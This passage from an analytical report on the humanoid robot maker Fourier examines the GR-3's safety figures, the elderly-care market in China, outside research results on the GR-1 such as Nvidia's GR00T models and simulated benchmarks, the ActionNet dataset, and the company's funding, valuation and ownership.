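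The GR-3's brochure lists no safety certificate, though makers of industrial arms often advertise theirs prominently. The catalogue of FAIRINO, which makes arms that work beside people, lists three international standards: ISO 10218 for industrial robots, ISO 13849 for the parts of a control system that keep a machine safe, and ISO 15066 for contact between robots and workers. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, including ones that fetch things or help people move.

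The published joint limits show why measured contact forces would be useful. The GR-3's shoulder can produce 74.4 newton-metres, so with the hand 0.6 metres away it could push with

74.4 ÷ 0.6 = 124 newtons

ISO 15066 limits steady force on the face to 65 newtons, and its limits are for workers, not for people with thin skin or brittle bones. At the shoulder's top speed, the same hand would move at about 4.7 metres a second, 37 times as fast as the M2 arm trainer's quickest setting. Software can keep the robot well below both figures, but a buyer needs to know the software limits and whether they still apply when a sensor fails.

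The padding helps with small bumps. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms moving at one metre a second has 1.5 joules of kinetic energy. If it hits someone, foam that compresses by 2 centimetres reduces the average force to 75 newtons, compared with 750 for a hard surface that stops the arm in 2 millimetres. But a toppling GR-3 would have nearly 500 joules, and stopping it over the same 2 centimetres of foam would take an average force of about 25,000 newtons. The person and robot would both move, which would lower that figure, but padding can't make such a fall safe.

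Fourier's emergency stop could itself cause a fall because, according to the manual, it cuts power to the actuators at once. Having the robot sit or kneel first would be safer, but that takes time, and the person may be underneath. For care work, the most useful missing document would be a test report that covers falls, contact forces, and what the robot does when it loses its network connection or its view of the patient. Hospitals would also need instructions for disinfecting a fabric surface that dozens of patients touch.

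### Is care a good first market?

China has a large need for care. It had 323 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025 and only 3.57 rehabilitation therapists per 100,000 people, against an international benchmark of 50, according to Securities Times. The government's target for 2026–2030, 16 per 100,000, would still be less than a third of the benchmark. There are also signs of funding. China's medical insurance authority allows hospitals to list AI assistance as an extension of existing rehabilitation services, and a government plan from July 2026 lists care robots as a priority.

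Fourier is better placed than most humanoid makers to benefit from this demand, because more than 300 rehabilitation departments in China already have its RehabHub. Gu told 每日经济新闻 that Fourier would prove its products in hospitals first and then move to communities and homes. That order is sensible because, according to the newspaper, hospital rehabilitation is the most commercially mature of these markets, while care homes are expanding and home products are still in development.

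Much of the demand in care is for physical help, and the machines that have reduced the workload are exoskeletons. Yang Zhihao, now head of Fourier's rehabilitation innovation projects, told Securities Times that walking practice used to take two or three therapists and care workers, who had to bend, support and pull the patient, but takes only one with an exoskeleton. A GR-3 that chats with the patient does not replace any of those people. Each of its arms can carry only 3 kilograms, so it also can't help much with lifting, washing or using the toilet, which take up much of a care worker's day.

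Yang answers that patients also need conversation and emotional contact during treatment. Loneliness is a real problem, and a robot that persuades someone to exercise for ten more minutes could improve their recovery without touching them. Qiu Jiadi is deputy head of rehabilitation at Gaohang, one of Fourier's showcase customers. Qiu said that robots cut the labour needed for the same hours of treatment by two-thirds, which frees therapists for difficult cases and for patients' psychological support. The GR-3 is aimed at that support, which Qiu said robots cannot provide and should not replace.

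The two positions are compatible if the GR-3 fills hours when nobody would otherwise be talking to the patient, though it is probably not the cheapest way to do that. A care station that opened in Beijing in March 2026 uses more than 40 types of robot, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing E-Town Launches World's First Senior Care Station Equipped with Robots* (2026). One plays Chinese chess, another makes pancakes and others take meal orders. A robot that only plays chess doesn't need legs, and if it breaks, the meal service can continue.

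A humanoid becomes more attractive once it can do several physical jobs in the same room. Liu Lizheng, who leads humanoid projects at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected robots to manage caregiving tasks such as pushing a wheelchair within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030, according to China Daily's *'Sympathetic' humanoids at vanguard of robot solutions to elderly care* (2025). Liu develops a competing care robot and has reason to be optimistic, but even by this estimate Fourier will have to sell the GR-3 mainly as a companion for several years. The GRW, with its stable base and stronger arms, may be ready for some physical care sooner if Fourier can show it is safe to lean on.

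## What outside laboratories have done with Fourier's robots and data

Researchers outside Fourier have published how many times its robots tried a task and how often they succeeded, which Fourier's exhibitions do not show. Nearly all of these experiments used the GR-1. The most detailed come from Nvidia, which used the GR-1 as its main humanoid when it developed GR00T N1, an AI model for controlling robots.

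### How GR00T N1 turns an instruction into a movement

GR00T N1 is a *vision-language-action model*, a robot policy that takes a written instruction as well as camera images and joint positions. Nvidia's paper *GR00T N1* (2025) describes two connected parts. The first is a vision-language model, already trained on internet data to match pictures with words. If the instruction is to put a lemon in a basket, this part identifies the lemon and the basket in the camera images about ten times a second. The second part uses the result to control the joints, up to 120 times a second.

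The second part starts with random movements and refines them. During training, the computer mixes each recorded movement with random numbers, or noise:

mixture = *t* × recorded movement + (1 − *t*) × noise

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recording). The model learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. If an operator moved the robot's elbow to 30 degrees and the random starting value is −10, the direction is +40 degrees. If the model predicts this correctly and takes four equal steps, the value goes from −10 to 0, 10, 20 and 30.

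This is less direct than predicting the angle itself, but it helps when there are several good ways to do something. A hand can go around a cup on the left or the right, and a model that learned the average of the two paths would knock the cup over. Starting from noise lets the model produce a path on one side.

GR00T N1 also takes four steps, but it handles all the joints together and plans 16 moments ahead. This takes 64 milliseconds on an L40, a server graphics card. The GR-1 has only a small desktop PC, so it probably relied on an outside computer in these tests.

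### Making 88 hours of recordings go further

Nvidia's operators recorded 88 hours of data by teleoperating a real GR-1. They wore wrist trackers and gloves that tracked their fingers, and software converted their movements into the robot's. An hour of recordings takes at least an hour of someone's time, so Nvidia added three kinds of data that were easier to obtain, along with recordings from other companies' robots.

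The first was 2,517 hours of video of people cooking, assembling things and using tools, mostly filmed from their own point of view. Such videos don't include joint angles, so another program compared each frame with a slightly later one and compressed the change into a short code. An arm moving to the left gets a similar code whether it belongs to a person or a robot, so the model can learn from both.

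Simulation supplied another 1,743 hours. Operators demonstrated tasks a few dozen times, and software cut the demonstrations into pieces, such as reaching for a cup. The software then moved the cup, adjusted the movement to fit, replayed it in the simulator and kept only the successful attempts. This produced 540,000 demonstrations.

Finally, Nvidia trained video generators on the 88 hours of recordings. Each generator took a real opening frame and a new instruction and produced a video of the GR-1 carrying out the instruction. Nvidia used another AI model to check, from eight frames of each video, whether the robot had followed it. This process produced 827 hours of synthetic footage.

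Simulated, generated and real GR-1s account for nearly a third of the 8,376 hours in the full training set, but the physical robot accounts for only about 1% of the total. Data from AgiBot, another Chinese humanoid maker, makes up 1,979 hours, far more than any other set of real-robot recordings. Fourier's robot was therefore much more important as the body Nvidia was designing for than as a source of real-robot data.

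### How well the GR-1 did

Nvidia tested the model on 13 tasks with real GR-1s. In five, the robot moved objects between trays, plates, baskets and similar containers. In three, the robot put something in a cabinet, drawer or chest and closed it. Three imitated factory work, such as packing machine parts and pouring screws from a mesh cup. In the last two, one GR-1 handed a cylinder to another, which put it in a bin.

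Before the tests, operators recorded 15 minutes to three hours of examples for each task. Nvidia compared GR00T N1 with Diffusion Policy, an established method that also refines noise into movements but here learned only from these recordings. Nvidia trained both models once with all the recordings and once with a tenth of them.

| Tasks | Diffusion Policy, a tenth of the data | GR00T N1, a tenth of the data | Diffusion Policy, all the data | GR00T N1, all the data |
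|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 3.0% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 82.0% |
| Putting away and closing | 14.3% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 70.9% |
| Factory tasks | 6.7% | 31.0% | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Two robots | 27.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| Average over tasks | 10.2% | 42.6% | 46.4% | 76.8% |

GR00T N1 did almost as well with a tenth of the data as Diffusion Policy did with all of it. That matters for a hospital or factory, which might be willing to record examples for an afternoon but not for weeks. GR00T N1's advantage over Diffusion Policy was much smaller in the factory tasks with full data, so broad training helps less when a robot has enough examples of a fixed routine.

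These percentages include partial credit. A robot that grasped an object but failed to place it could still get some of the points, so a score of 76.8% does not mean that it completed three-quarters of its attempts.

The robot also made only about ten attempts at each task, and five at packing machine parts. Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. These small samples explain some odd individual results. GR00T N1 scored 86.6% on the cabinet task with a tenth of the data and 69.7% with all of it, but the extra examples are unlikely to have made it that much worse. The overall lead over Diffusion Policy is much more reliable because it comes from well over a hundred attempts with each policy.

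Training on specific tasks also made the model lose an ability. When Nvidia put an apple to the left of the robot's hands, the broadly trained model picked it up with the left hand, passed it to the right and placed it in a basket, though its movements were jerky. After further training on recordings that used only the right hand, the model could no longer do this. If a care home trained a robot on the home's own routines, the robot might lose abilities it had shown in a demonstration.

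### Nvidia's later versions

In June 2025 Nvidia tested whether a GR-1 followed instructions by placing two fruits in front of it and asking it to put one of them on a plate. With GR00T N1, the robot picked the right fruit 46.6% of the time, about the same as chance. With the next version, it picked correctly 93.3% of the time and completed the task 83.0% of the time, up from 43.3%, according to Nvidia's *GR00T N1.5* (2025). Nvidia didn't give the number of attempts, but the percentages are consistent with about 30.

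The fruit test makes the first version's results less impressive, because a robot that has learned to pick up only lemons can do well at moving a lemon to a basket without understanding the request.

Unfamiliar objects were still difficult. On ten objects missing from its training data, GR00T N1 scored zero and N1.5 scored 15%. After Nvidia added videos of people handling the objects, N1.5 reached 55%. Zheng, Wang and colleagues, who developed the method for learning from such videos, found that one teleoperated demonstration of each new object gave 37.5% success. Adding videos of people raised this to 60%, and ten demonstrations with the videos raised it to 80%. Teaching the robot to handle a new object might therefore take a few minutes of teleoperation and some filming without a robot.

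Nvidia also used generated videos to teach 12 kinds of action for which it had no teleoperated recordings. N1.5 succeeded at these 38.3% of the time, compared with 13.1% for N1.

Nvidia then moved its main tests to other robots. Nvidia's *GR00T N1.6* (2025), published that December, describes work with a pair of YAM robot arms, AgiBot's Genie-1 and Unitree's G1. Nvidia (2026) named the same three when it released N1.7 in April. Neither announcement mentions a new test on a physical GR-1 or explains the change. N1.6 and N1.7 covered more ambitious tasks that combined walking and handling objects, and Nvidia had thousands of hours of new recordings from the other robots.

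The GR-1 is still part of the project. Nvidia kept the older training data for N1.6, lists simulated GR-1 demonstrations among the data for N1.7, and includes the GR-1 as an option in the sample code. But it also trained N1.7 on 20,854 hours of human video, which makes recordings from any one robot less important.

### The GR-1 as a standard simulated robot

Nvidia also released a simulated version of its tabletop tests, which researchers still use to compare robot policies. A virtual GR-1 moves objects between containers in 18 tasks, and in another six it puts an object in a cabinet, drawer or microwave and closes it. According to *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026), the policy controls 29 joints: 14 in the arms, 12 in the hands and three in the waist.

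Several 2026 papers report results from 50 attempts at each of the 24 tasks, or 1,200 in total. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 574 successes, and *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) reports 717 for its method, PILOT. The best results come from *world action models*, which both choose a movement and predict how the scene will change. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) introduced one called CF-WAM, and *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) introduced another, R²-WAM.

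| Policy | Published | Success on the simulated GR-1 |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 | March 2025 | 50.0% |
| CF-WAM | September 2026 | 82.5% |
| RoboSeed's policy | October 2026 | 47.8% |
| R²-WAM | October 2026 | 84.7% |
| PILOT | November 2026 | 59.8% |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because GR00T N1 reached 50% after 100 examples of each task, while *Making Foresight Actionable* used 1,000 for its main results. R²-WAM's lead over CF-WAM is 26 successes in 1,200 attempts, which could be chance. Even so, the best policies have improved a great deal in a year and a half.

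R²-WAM moved food from a cutting board to a pan 98% of the time, but put a cup in a drawer and closed the drawer only 54% of the time. Both R²-WAM and the policy in *RoboSeed* had trouble with shelves that had several levels. Videos of the *RoboSeed* policy show the robot closing its hand before it reaches the object, sweeping the object away, or carrying on after a failed grasp until time runs out, without detecting that its hand is empty.

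These scores don't measure much of Fourier's engineering, because simulated joints don't wear out and a laboratory can run the tests without buying a GR-1. The benchmark helps keep the robot familiar to researchers, some of whom may later want a real one, but it is based on Fourier's oldest humanoid.

### Learning in one room and working in another

Before GR00T N1, researchers at Stanford and four other universities used a GR-1 to study a more basic problem. A robot that learns to pick up a cup in a laboratory often fails in a kitchen, where the light, table and background are different. In *Generalizable Humanoid Manipulation with 3D Diffusion Policies*, Ze, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by giving the robot 3D shapes instead of pictures.

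A sensor added to the GR-1's head measured the distance to thousands of points in front of the robot. A white cup has the same shape in these measurements whether it sits on a white table or on dark wood, although it looks very different in photographs of the two. The policy controlling the robot used 4,096 points and ran on the robot's own computer, updating its movements 15 times a second.

An operator wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset taught the robot to move a cup, pour and wipe, recording 100 examples of each task, all in one room. Ze and colleagues then compared their method with the best image-based policy they had, making ten attempts under each condition.

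| Condition | Task | Image-based policy | Policy using measured points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training room | Moving a cup | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Training room | Pouring | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| New objects | Moving a cup | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| New objects | Pouring | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| New camera angle | Moving a cup | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| New camera angle | Pouring | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| New room | Moving a cup | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
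| New room | Pouring | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 9 to 2, so ten attempts are enough to show that the new method is better in a new room. But the robot's true success rate with that method could be below 60%, even though it succeeded in 90% of these attempts.

The image-based policy did better in a longer test under familiar conditions, with 99 successful grasps in 147 attempts (67%), compared with 75 in 139 (54%) for the new method. Images may be the better choice for a robot that always works at the same table, but one that moves between patients' rooms has more to gain from measured shapes.

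The researchers counted successes in only one new room, a kitchen. They also filmed the robot in offices and meeting rooms near their laboratory and said they had not selected the scenes for good results, but they published no success rates for them. The objects stayed within a ten-centimetre square, so the robot never had to search for anything.

In this study, Ze and colleagues disabled the GR-1's legs and fixed it to a cart, whose height a person could adjust to suit each table. They explained that the limits of current humanoid hardware still made balance difficult.

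### Walking with the GR-1 and N1

Another group, led by researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked on walking. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with Perceptive Internal Model*, Long, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave the robot a map of the ground around it, which the computer updates from a laser scanner or depth cameras as the robot moves. The walking policy receives the heights of 96 points in a rectangle measuring 0.8 by 1.2 metres. Because the map includes ground that the robot has already passed, the policy still receives the heights under the robot's feet when the sensors can't measure them.

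The policy learned by trial and error in a simulator, where it could read the exact height of the ground. It earned points for moving at the requested speed and lost points for stumbling, slipping or putting its feet too close together. It also learned to predict the robot's speed a moment later, which is important for balance and hard to measure directly. Training took three hours on a single desktop PC graphics card.

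Long and colleagues did most of their detailed tests on Unitree's H1, which climbed stairs 15 centimetres high, stepped onto a wooden platform and jumped across a gap. Each stair was only as deep as the robot's foot was long, so a misplaced foot could catch the next stair or slip off. The team reported a success rate of over 90% on continuous stairs but did not give the number of attempts.

The researchers used the same training process for the GR-1 as for the H1 and showed photographs of the GR-1 walking over varied ground. The GR-1's ankles move in two directions, while the H1's move in only one. The result shows that the method can work on a second robot, but not how often the GR-1 fell or whether it could climb the same stairs as the H1.

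*Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested a single walking control program on robots from several makers, including Fourier's N1. The program kept the N1, Unitree's G1 and two Booster robots upright in every trial. The N1 missed the requested forward speed by an average of 0.09 metres a second, about an eighth of its listed walking speed, compared with 0.047 for the G1. That difference could easily arise because the program suits the G1's body slightly better, so it is weak evidence about the hardware.

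*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), on robots that copy movements in real time, also cites the N1. Fourier helped fund the work through ETH Zurich's foundation, so it reflects the company's university partnerships more than an independent choice of robot.

Outside laboratories seem to have published no experiments with a physical GR-3 yet, and the GR-2 appears mainly in Fourier's own recordings. The lack of GR-3 experiments is significant because Fourier wants to sell that robot for care.

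### How much credit belongs to the robot

Nvidia tested two policies on the same robot, a GR-1, with the same full set of task recordings. The robot scored 46.4% with Diffusion Policy and 76.8% with GR00T N1. Because the hardware didn't change, all of the gain came from the policy and its broader training. This is the clearest evidence that software matters more than hardware in these tests.

The robot still limits what a policy can do. Ze and colleagues chose a cup almost as large as the GR-1's hand, so a small error in the arm would have made the hand miss the cup or knock it away. The robot succeeded, so its arms were accurate enough for this task. Its hands, though, came from another company, Inspire Robots. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) also describes a GR-1 with another maker's hands, from Psyonic. That paper's count of the robot's motors matches Fourier's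 manual, so at least the basic specification is accurate.

To compare Fourier's hardware with a competitor's, a laboratory would have to train the same policy in the same way on both robots. Nvidia came fairly close in 2025. Its GR00T N1.5 model put the right fruit on the plate 98.8% of the time on a Unitree G1, after training on 1,000 demonstrations with that robot, and 83.0% of the time on Fourier's GR-1. Nvidia did not report equivalent extra training for the GR-1, so the G1's higher score may have nothing to do with its hardware.

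The experiments offer a little evidence on reliability. Ze and colleagues counted 2,253 attempts on a real GR-1, and the robots' arms must have made many thousands of movements during Nvidia's 88 hours of recordings. Neither group reported how often something broke. Nvidia thanked Fourier's founder, Gu Jie, and five others at the company for supporting and maintaining its robots. Ze's group thanked Gu, Zhou Bin and Cai Yusheng for help with the hardware. Such help is normal with a new machine, but an ordinary customer might not get the same support.

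The best-documented tests also covered handling and walking separately. Nvidia's tasks took place at a table, Ze's robot stood on a cart, and Long's group did not have the GR-1 carry anything. A robot that fetches a glass of water has to do both. If it walks to the table, picks up the glass and walks back, and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the job only about 73% of the time.

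### ActionNet

In March 2025, Fourier also released a dataset for researchers called ActionNet, which contains more than 30,000 recordings of its robots handling objects, about 140 hours in total. According to Fourier, operators wore Apple Vision Pro headsets and saw through the robot's camera while the robot copied their hand movements. They used the GR-2 and two versions of the GR-1, with both 6-joint and 12-joint hands.

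The robots mostly worked at tables. They picked things up, poured, inserted parts, placed objects precisely and opened cabinets, using items such as cups, clamps and measuring tapes. A typical recording lasts about 15 seconds. Fourier says each includes colour video, a second video that records distances, and the positions of all the robot's joints. The distance measurements make the collection suitable for methods like Ze's, and Fourier included a version of that method in its released training software.

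An AI model described each recording from 26 of its frames, and people then checked the descriptions. Fourier says the descriptions average 53 words. It may have meant 53 characters, since the example on the download page, about putting a lemon in a box, has nine words.

ActionNet is useful mainly because its data comes from robots with fingered hands. Many robot datasets use two-jaw grippers, so they can't be used to teach a policy how to move individual fingers. ActionNet has 140 hours of data, more than the real GR-1 recordings Nvidia used for GR00T N1 but only about a fourteenth of the AgiBot data in the same project.

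A large dataset can still have serious quality problems. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robotics Pioneer Fourier Makes Humanoid Dataset Open Source* cites an unnamed person in the industry who said that fewer than 1% of recordings bought from third parties might be usable. The remark was about bought data in general, so it doesn't show how many of Fourier's recordings are usable. Fourier trained three kinds of policy on its dataset and called the results impressive, but it published videos and no success rates.

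The licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, lets people use and adapt the recordings for non-commercial purposes if they credit Fourier and share any adapted version under the same terms. Those terms suit universities, but a startup would need Fourier's permission to use the recordings in a product. The accompanying software has a separate licence that allows commercial use.

It is hard to tell how much outside researchers have used ActionNet. *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025) and *WLA³* (2026) both cite it, but researchers often cite a dataset just to compare it with their own, so neither citation shows that anyone trained a policy on it. The download page showed 230 downloads in one month of 2026, more than a year after the release, which suggests steady interest but doesn't show whether anyone used the data in experiments. Fourier told Yicai Global that it planned more datasets, including one on leg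 movements.

### Unitree and GigaAI

There is no reliable public count of how many papers use each company's robots. A simple search would be misleading, partly because an unrelated AI model for robots is also called GR-2. The studies described here suggest that laboratories use Unitree's robots more than Fourier's, but they are too few to settle the question. Long's group did its detailed tests on Unitree's H1, and Nvidia went from using mainly Fourier's GR-1 to using Unitree's G1 and other robots. Unitree's low prices probably help, since a laboratory that expects its robot to fall may prefer one it can afford to replace.

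Fourier's July 2026 agreement with GigaAI gives it another way to get better policies. Gasgoo reported that GigaAI would supply vision-language-action models, the same type as GR00T N1, and world action models, the type that now performs best on the simulated GR-1. Fourier would contribute robots, components, software for installing the models and places to try them. The companies plan to work in health care, manufacturing, services and education.

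This division of labour is sensible if the policy is the main limit on a robot's performance. A working model from GigaAI could improve robots that Fourier has already built, just as GR00T N1 improved the results of an existing GR-1. But Gasgoo gave no success rates for GigaAI's models on Fourier's robots. GigaAI also has a robot platform, called Maker, and the partners want their joint system to run on various robots. If it does, Fourier's competitors may be able to use it too.

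## Funding rounds, owners and valuation

Fourier is a private company and does not have to publish accounts. The best public record of who owns it is a filing by one of its smaller shareholders, Zhejiang Runyang New Material Technology (润阳科技), a foam manufacturer listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Runyang had to disclose the terms when it agreed to pay 300 million yuan for 3.5% of Fourier in 2025. The filing, *关于对外投资暨增资上海傅利叶智能科技有限公司的进展公告* (2025), lists every direct shareholder, the price and the special rights that came with the shares.

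### The rounds

CNMRA counted nine funding rounds by January 2025. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Fourier Intelligence Raise?* lists five and gives amounts for the earliest three of those: $5 million in 2018, $14.1 million in 2020 and $14.9 million in 2021. These amounts are the least certain figures in Fourier's funding history because they come from a data company rather than from Fourier or an investor.

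Fourier's first large foreign backer was Prosperity7 Ventures, the venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco. It led a funding round of undisclosed size in July 2021, according to MergerLinks' *Prosperity7 Ventures led a Series C+ round in Fourier Intelligence* (2021).

SoftBank Vision Fund 2 led the series D round in January 2022, which raised 400 million yuan, or about $63 million. Prosperity7 invested again, according to NR Times' *Fourier Intelligence secures further investment* (2022), and the Chinese venture firm Vision Plus Capital joined. Gu Jie said the money would go towards robot technology and deploying rehabilitation robots worldwide, according to Pandaily's *Chinese Intelligent Robot Company Fourier Intelligence Completes Series D Round*. AVCJ's *Deal focus* reported a more ambitious plan to move from making machines to providing complete treatment services. Those services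 don't seem to have become the main business, since Sacra says most of Fourier's revenue comes from equipment sales.

On 7 January 2025, Fourier announced a series E round of nearly 800 million yuan, much of it apparently from Shanghai investors. Runyang invested that summer and called the deal "E3" in its filing, which suggests that Fourier sold series E in several parts.

| Date | Round | Amount | Named investors | Kind of investor | Stated purpose | Evidence |
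|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A | $5 million | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not stated | ZoomInfo |
| 2020 | B | $14.1 million | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not stated | ZoomInfo |
| 2021 | C | $14.9 million | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not stated | ZoomInfo |
| July 2021 | C+ | Undisclosed | Prosperity7 (lead) | Foreign fund | Expansion abroad and technology | Company statement quoted by MergerLinks |
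| January 2022 | D | 400 million yuan | SoftBank Vision Fund 2 (lead), Prosperity7, Vision Plus | Two foreign funds, one Chinese venture fund | Technology and wider use of rehabilitation robots | Press reports; all three appear in the 2025 shareholder list |
| January 2025 | E | Nearly 800 million yuan | Guoxin Investment, Pudong Venture Capital, Zhangjiang Science Investment, Zhangke Yaokun Fund, Prosperity7, Junshan Capital | Mainly Shanghai investors, some state-backed; one foreign fund | Not stated | Announcement reported by CNMRA; most appear in the 2025 shareholder list |
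| August 2025 | E3 | 300 million yuan | Runyang | Listed industrial company | For Runyang, new uses for its foam | Runyang's filing; Sacra for the closing date |

Sacra puts Fourier's total funding at about $246 million. The true total is probably higher, because Sacra's figure leaves out amounts that Fourier and its investors didn't disclose, such as Prosperity7's investment in July 2021.

### What a valuation of 8 billion yuan means

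When investors buy new shares, they first agree with the company on what it is worth without their money. This is the *pre-money valuation*. Adding the new money gives the *post-money valuation*, which determines how much of the company the investors get. If Fourier was worth 8 billion yuan and raised 800 million, about as much as in series E, the calculation would be:

8 billion + 0.8 billion = 8.8 billion

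0.8 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 9%

The new investors would get 9% rather than 10% because their own money is now part of what the company is worth.

The 8 billion figure comes from Runyang's deal, not from the January round. Runyang first published it on 24 May 2025, in *关于筹划对外投资事项的提示性公告*, as Fourier's value before Runyang's investment. If Fourier had already been worth 8.8 billion after series E in January, Runyang would have paid about 9% less per share than the January investors. More likely, the 8 billion already included the January money, which would put Fourier at about 7.2 billion before series E and give the series E investors about 10% of the company.

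The shareholder list fits Runyang's price better than a price based on a valuation of 8.8 billion yuan. In May, Guoxin, Zhangjiang, Zhangke Yaokun and a Pudong fund that probably belongs to Pudong Venture Capital together held 9.3% of Fourier. At Runyang's price, that stake was worth about 747 million yuan, close to what the whole round raised. At the higher price, it would have cost about 820 million yuan, more than the round raised, even though Prosperity7 and Junshan also took part. This is only a rough check, because the four may have bought some of their shares at other times.

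Runyang invested 300 million yuan at a post-money valuation of 8.3 billion yuan, which would have given it 3.61% of Fourier. But Fourier was also issuing new shares for its staff, equal to 3% of the enlarged company, which reduced Runyang's stake to about 3.5% (3.61% × 0.97).

### What Runyang got for its money

Fourier's 8 billion yuan valuation is based on the price Runyang agreed for a small stake, not on an offer for the whole company. Runyang's shares also came with protections that make them worth more than ordinary shares.

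One is a right to get its money back. In circumstances set out in the shareholders' agreement, Runyang can make Fourier, its founding shareholders or both buy back the shares. They would have to pay whichever is higher: the original price plus 8% compound interest a year and any unpaid dividends, or the shares' portion of Fourier's net assets. After three years, the price with interest would be

300 million × 1.08³ ≈ 378 million yuan

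Runyang would also rank ahead of all earlier investors. Its filing does not specify what triggers this right, which matters because Chinese venture contracts often include failure to go public by a certain date as a trigger.

Runyang also has *full-ratchet* protection against a fall in the share price. If Fourier later sells new shares for less, Runyang's purchase price drops to match, however few shares Fourier sells. If the next investor paid half as much per share, Runyang would be entitled to twice as many shares for its 300 million yuan. At the other shareholders' expense, its stake would rise from 3.5% to about 6.8% before counting the new investor's shares.

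An employee with ordinary shares has neither protection. Multiplying every share in Fourier by Runyang's price therefore overstates what they are worth together.

Runyang also had a business reason to invest. It told shareholders that the deal would help it find new uses for its foam and develop materials for emerging industries. The foam-padded GR-3 came out five days after the deal closed, but Runyang didn't mention a contract to supply Fourier in either of its 2025 filings. Runyang also published the 8 billion valuation before finishing its checks on Fourier, and the figure was the same a month later. It therefore looks more like a starting point for the negotiations than a result of the checks, though the price may still be right.

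The investment was large for Runyang, whose foam goes mostly into flooring and other building products. The 300 million yuan is about a quarter of the company's net assets, and its profit for the first half of 2026 was only about 3 million, according to 润阳科技's *2026年半年度报告* (2026). The report shows 310 million yuan of long-term shareholdings in June 2026 and records no change in their value for the half-year. Fourier probably accounts for nearly all of these holdings. If so, Runyang still valued its stake at what it had paid, though companies often do this with unlisted shares when there is no newer price.

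### Who owns and controls Fourier

| Shareholder | Stake after Runyang's investment |
|---|---|
| Gu Jie, in his own name | 10.8% |
| SoftBank Vision Fund 2 | 9.5% |
| Prosperity7 | 9.3% |
| Four partnerships that probably hold shares for founders and staff | 21.4% |
| New staff share plan | 3.0% |
| Four Shanghai investors from series E | 8.7% |
| Guozhong's fund for small and medium-sized companies | 5.7% |
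| Two Vision Plus funds | 4.2% |
| Two Sequoia (红杉) funds | 3.9% |
| Runyang | 3.5% |
| Ten others | 20.1% |

The new staff plan holds its shares through a partnership named after the mathematician Leibniz. Four older partnerships have similar names, including Pascal, Fibonacci and a variant spelling of Fourier. They probably serve the same purpose, but the filing doesn't include the names of the people behind them. If those people are founders and staff, insiders own about 35% of the company.

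Gu's control depends more on the board than on his shares. The founding shareholders can nominate six of the eleven directors. SoftBank, Aramco, Vision Plus, the Guozhong fund and a fund called Wuxi Baiaoji (无锡佰奥基) can nominate one each. As long as the founding shareholders' six nominees vote together, the other directors can't outvote them. Runyang and the Shanghai investors from series E have no seat of their own under these terms.

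State-backed investors can still be useful to a company like Fourier by helping it find premises, introducing it to public hospitals or making a bank more willing to lend. In return, they may want it to keep its jobs and factory in the district. Fourier is based in Pudong, and 凤凰网's *傅利叶融资困局* (2026) describes Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Science Investment as backed by the Shanghai state.

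There is little evidence that these investors have brought anything besides money. According to Runyang, Fourier had worked on more than 20 government-backed projects by June 2025, including six national ones and twelve at city level, but nothing in the filing connects them to particular shareholders. The Gaohang rehabilitation centre began using Fourier's machines about three years before the series E round.

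SoftBank and Prosperity7, Aramco's venture fund, together own nearly 19% of Fourier. An American partner such as Meta might be reassured that Fourier has dealt with large foreign investors for years. It might also worry about confidentiality, because directors nominated by two foreign investors and several Chinese funds could see board papers about a secret prototype. There is no evidence that SoftBank or Aramco had any part in the work on Max. Even with their investment, Fourier is still a Shanghai company with Chinese state-backed shareholders.

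### Revenue, profit and staff

Fourier's revenue and profit are not publicly known. Gu said in early 2022 that the company had seen "almost 3 times growth in revenue in 2021", according to The Robot Report, but the article didn't include an amount. He later said that the overseas rehabilitation business had grown by about 100% in a year, again with no amount given. Runyang's two 2025 filings list Fourier's shareholders down to a stake of about 0.1% but don't include its sales or profit.

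No published figures separate Fourier's medical business from its humanoid business. Sacra considers rehabilitation the more mature business and says it helps pay for humanoid research. That is plausible because Fourier has sold medical machines since 2017. But Fourier also raised about 1.1 billion yuan from investors in 2025, so medical sales can't have been the only funding for its humanoids.

The work for Meta may not bring in much revenue. Several people in the industry told 凤凰网 that Fourier had designed and built a few prototypes for Meta, and a few more for Amazon's cloud business, AWS. They said Fourier accepted the costs to win well-known customers, and that the work was neither a large order nor a long-term joint development project. A few prototypes can't support a company of Fourier's size. Their account fits Meta's statement that the robots are for internal research, but fits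 less well with the Meta vice president's long stay at the factory.

Fourier had more than 600 employees in June 2025, according to Runyang. A person close to the company told 凤凰网 in November 2026 that Fourier was under considerable financial pressure and had cut some research and development staff, but gave no numbers.

If Fourier had spent the whole 1.1 billion yuan between January 2025 and the end of October 2026, it would have spent about 50 million yuan a month more than it earned. With 600 employees, that is about 83,000 yuan per person per month, far more than ordinary salaries would explain. Spending on that scale is possible because developing several robots at once is expensive. But the pressure could also come from investors who want their money back, even if Fourier still has cash.

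### Plans for a stock market listing

Fourier has taken one step towards a listing by converting from a limited liability company, which cannot list on a mainland Chinese exchange, to a company limited by shares. It was still a limited liability company in June 2025, but by August 2026 润阳科技 was using Fourier's new name as a company limited by shares.

凤凰网 reported in November 2026 that Fourier had not filed a prospectus or registered for "tutoring", the period in which a securities firm prepares a company to apply for a listing. Several Chinese robot makers of similar age have already listed or applied. A person close to Fourier said its institutional investors and original shareholders were all waiting for a listing so they could sell.

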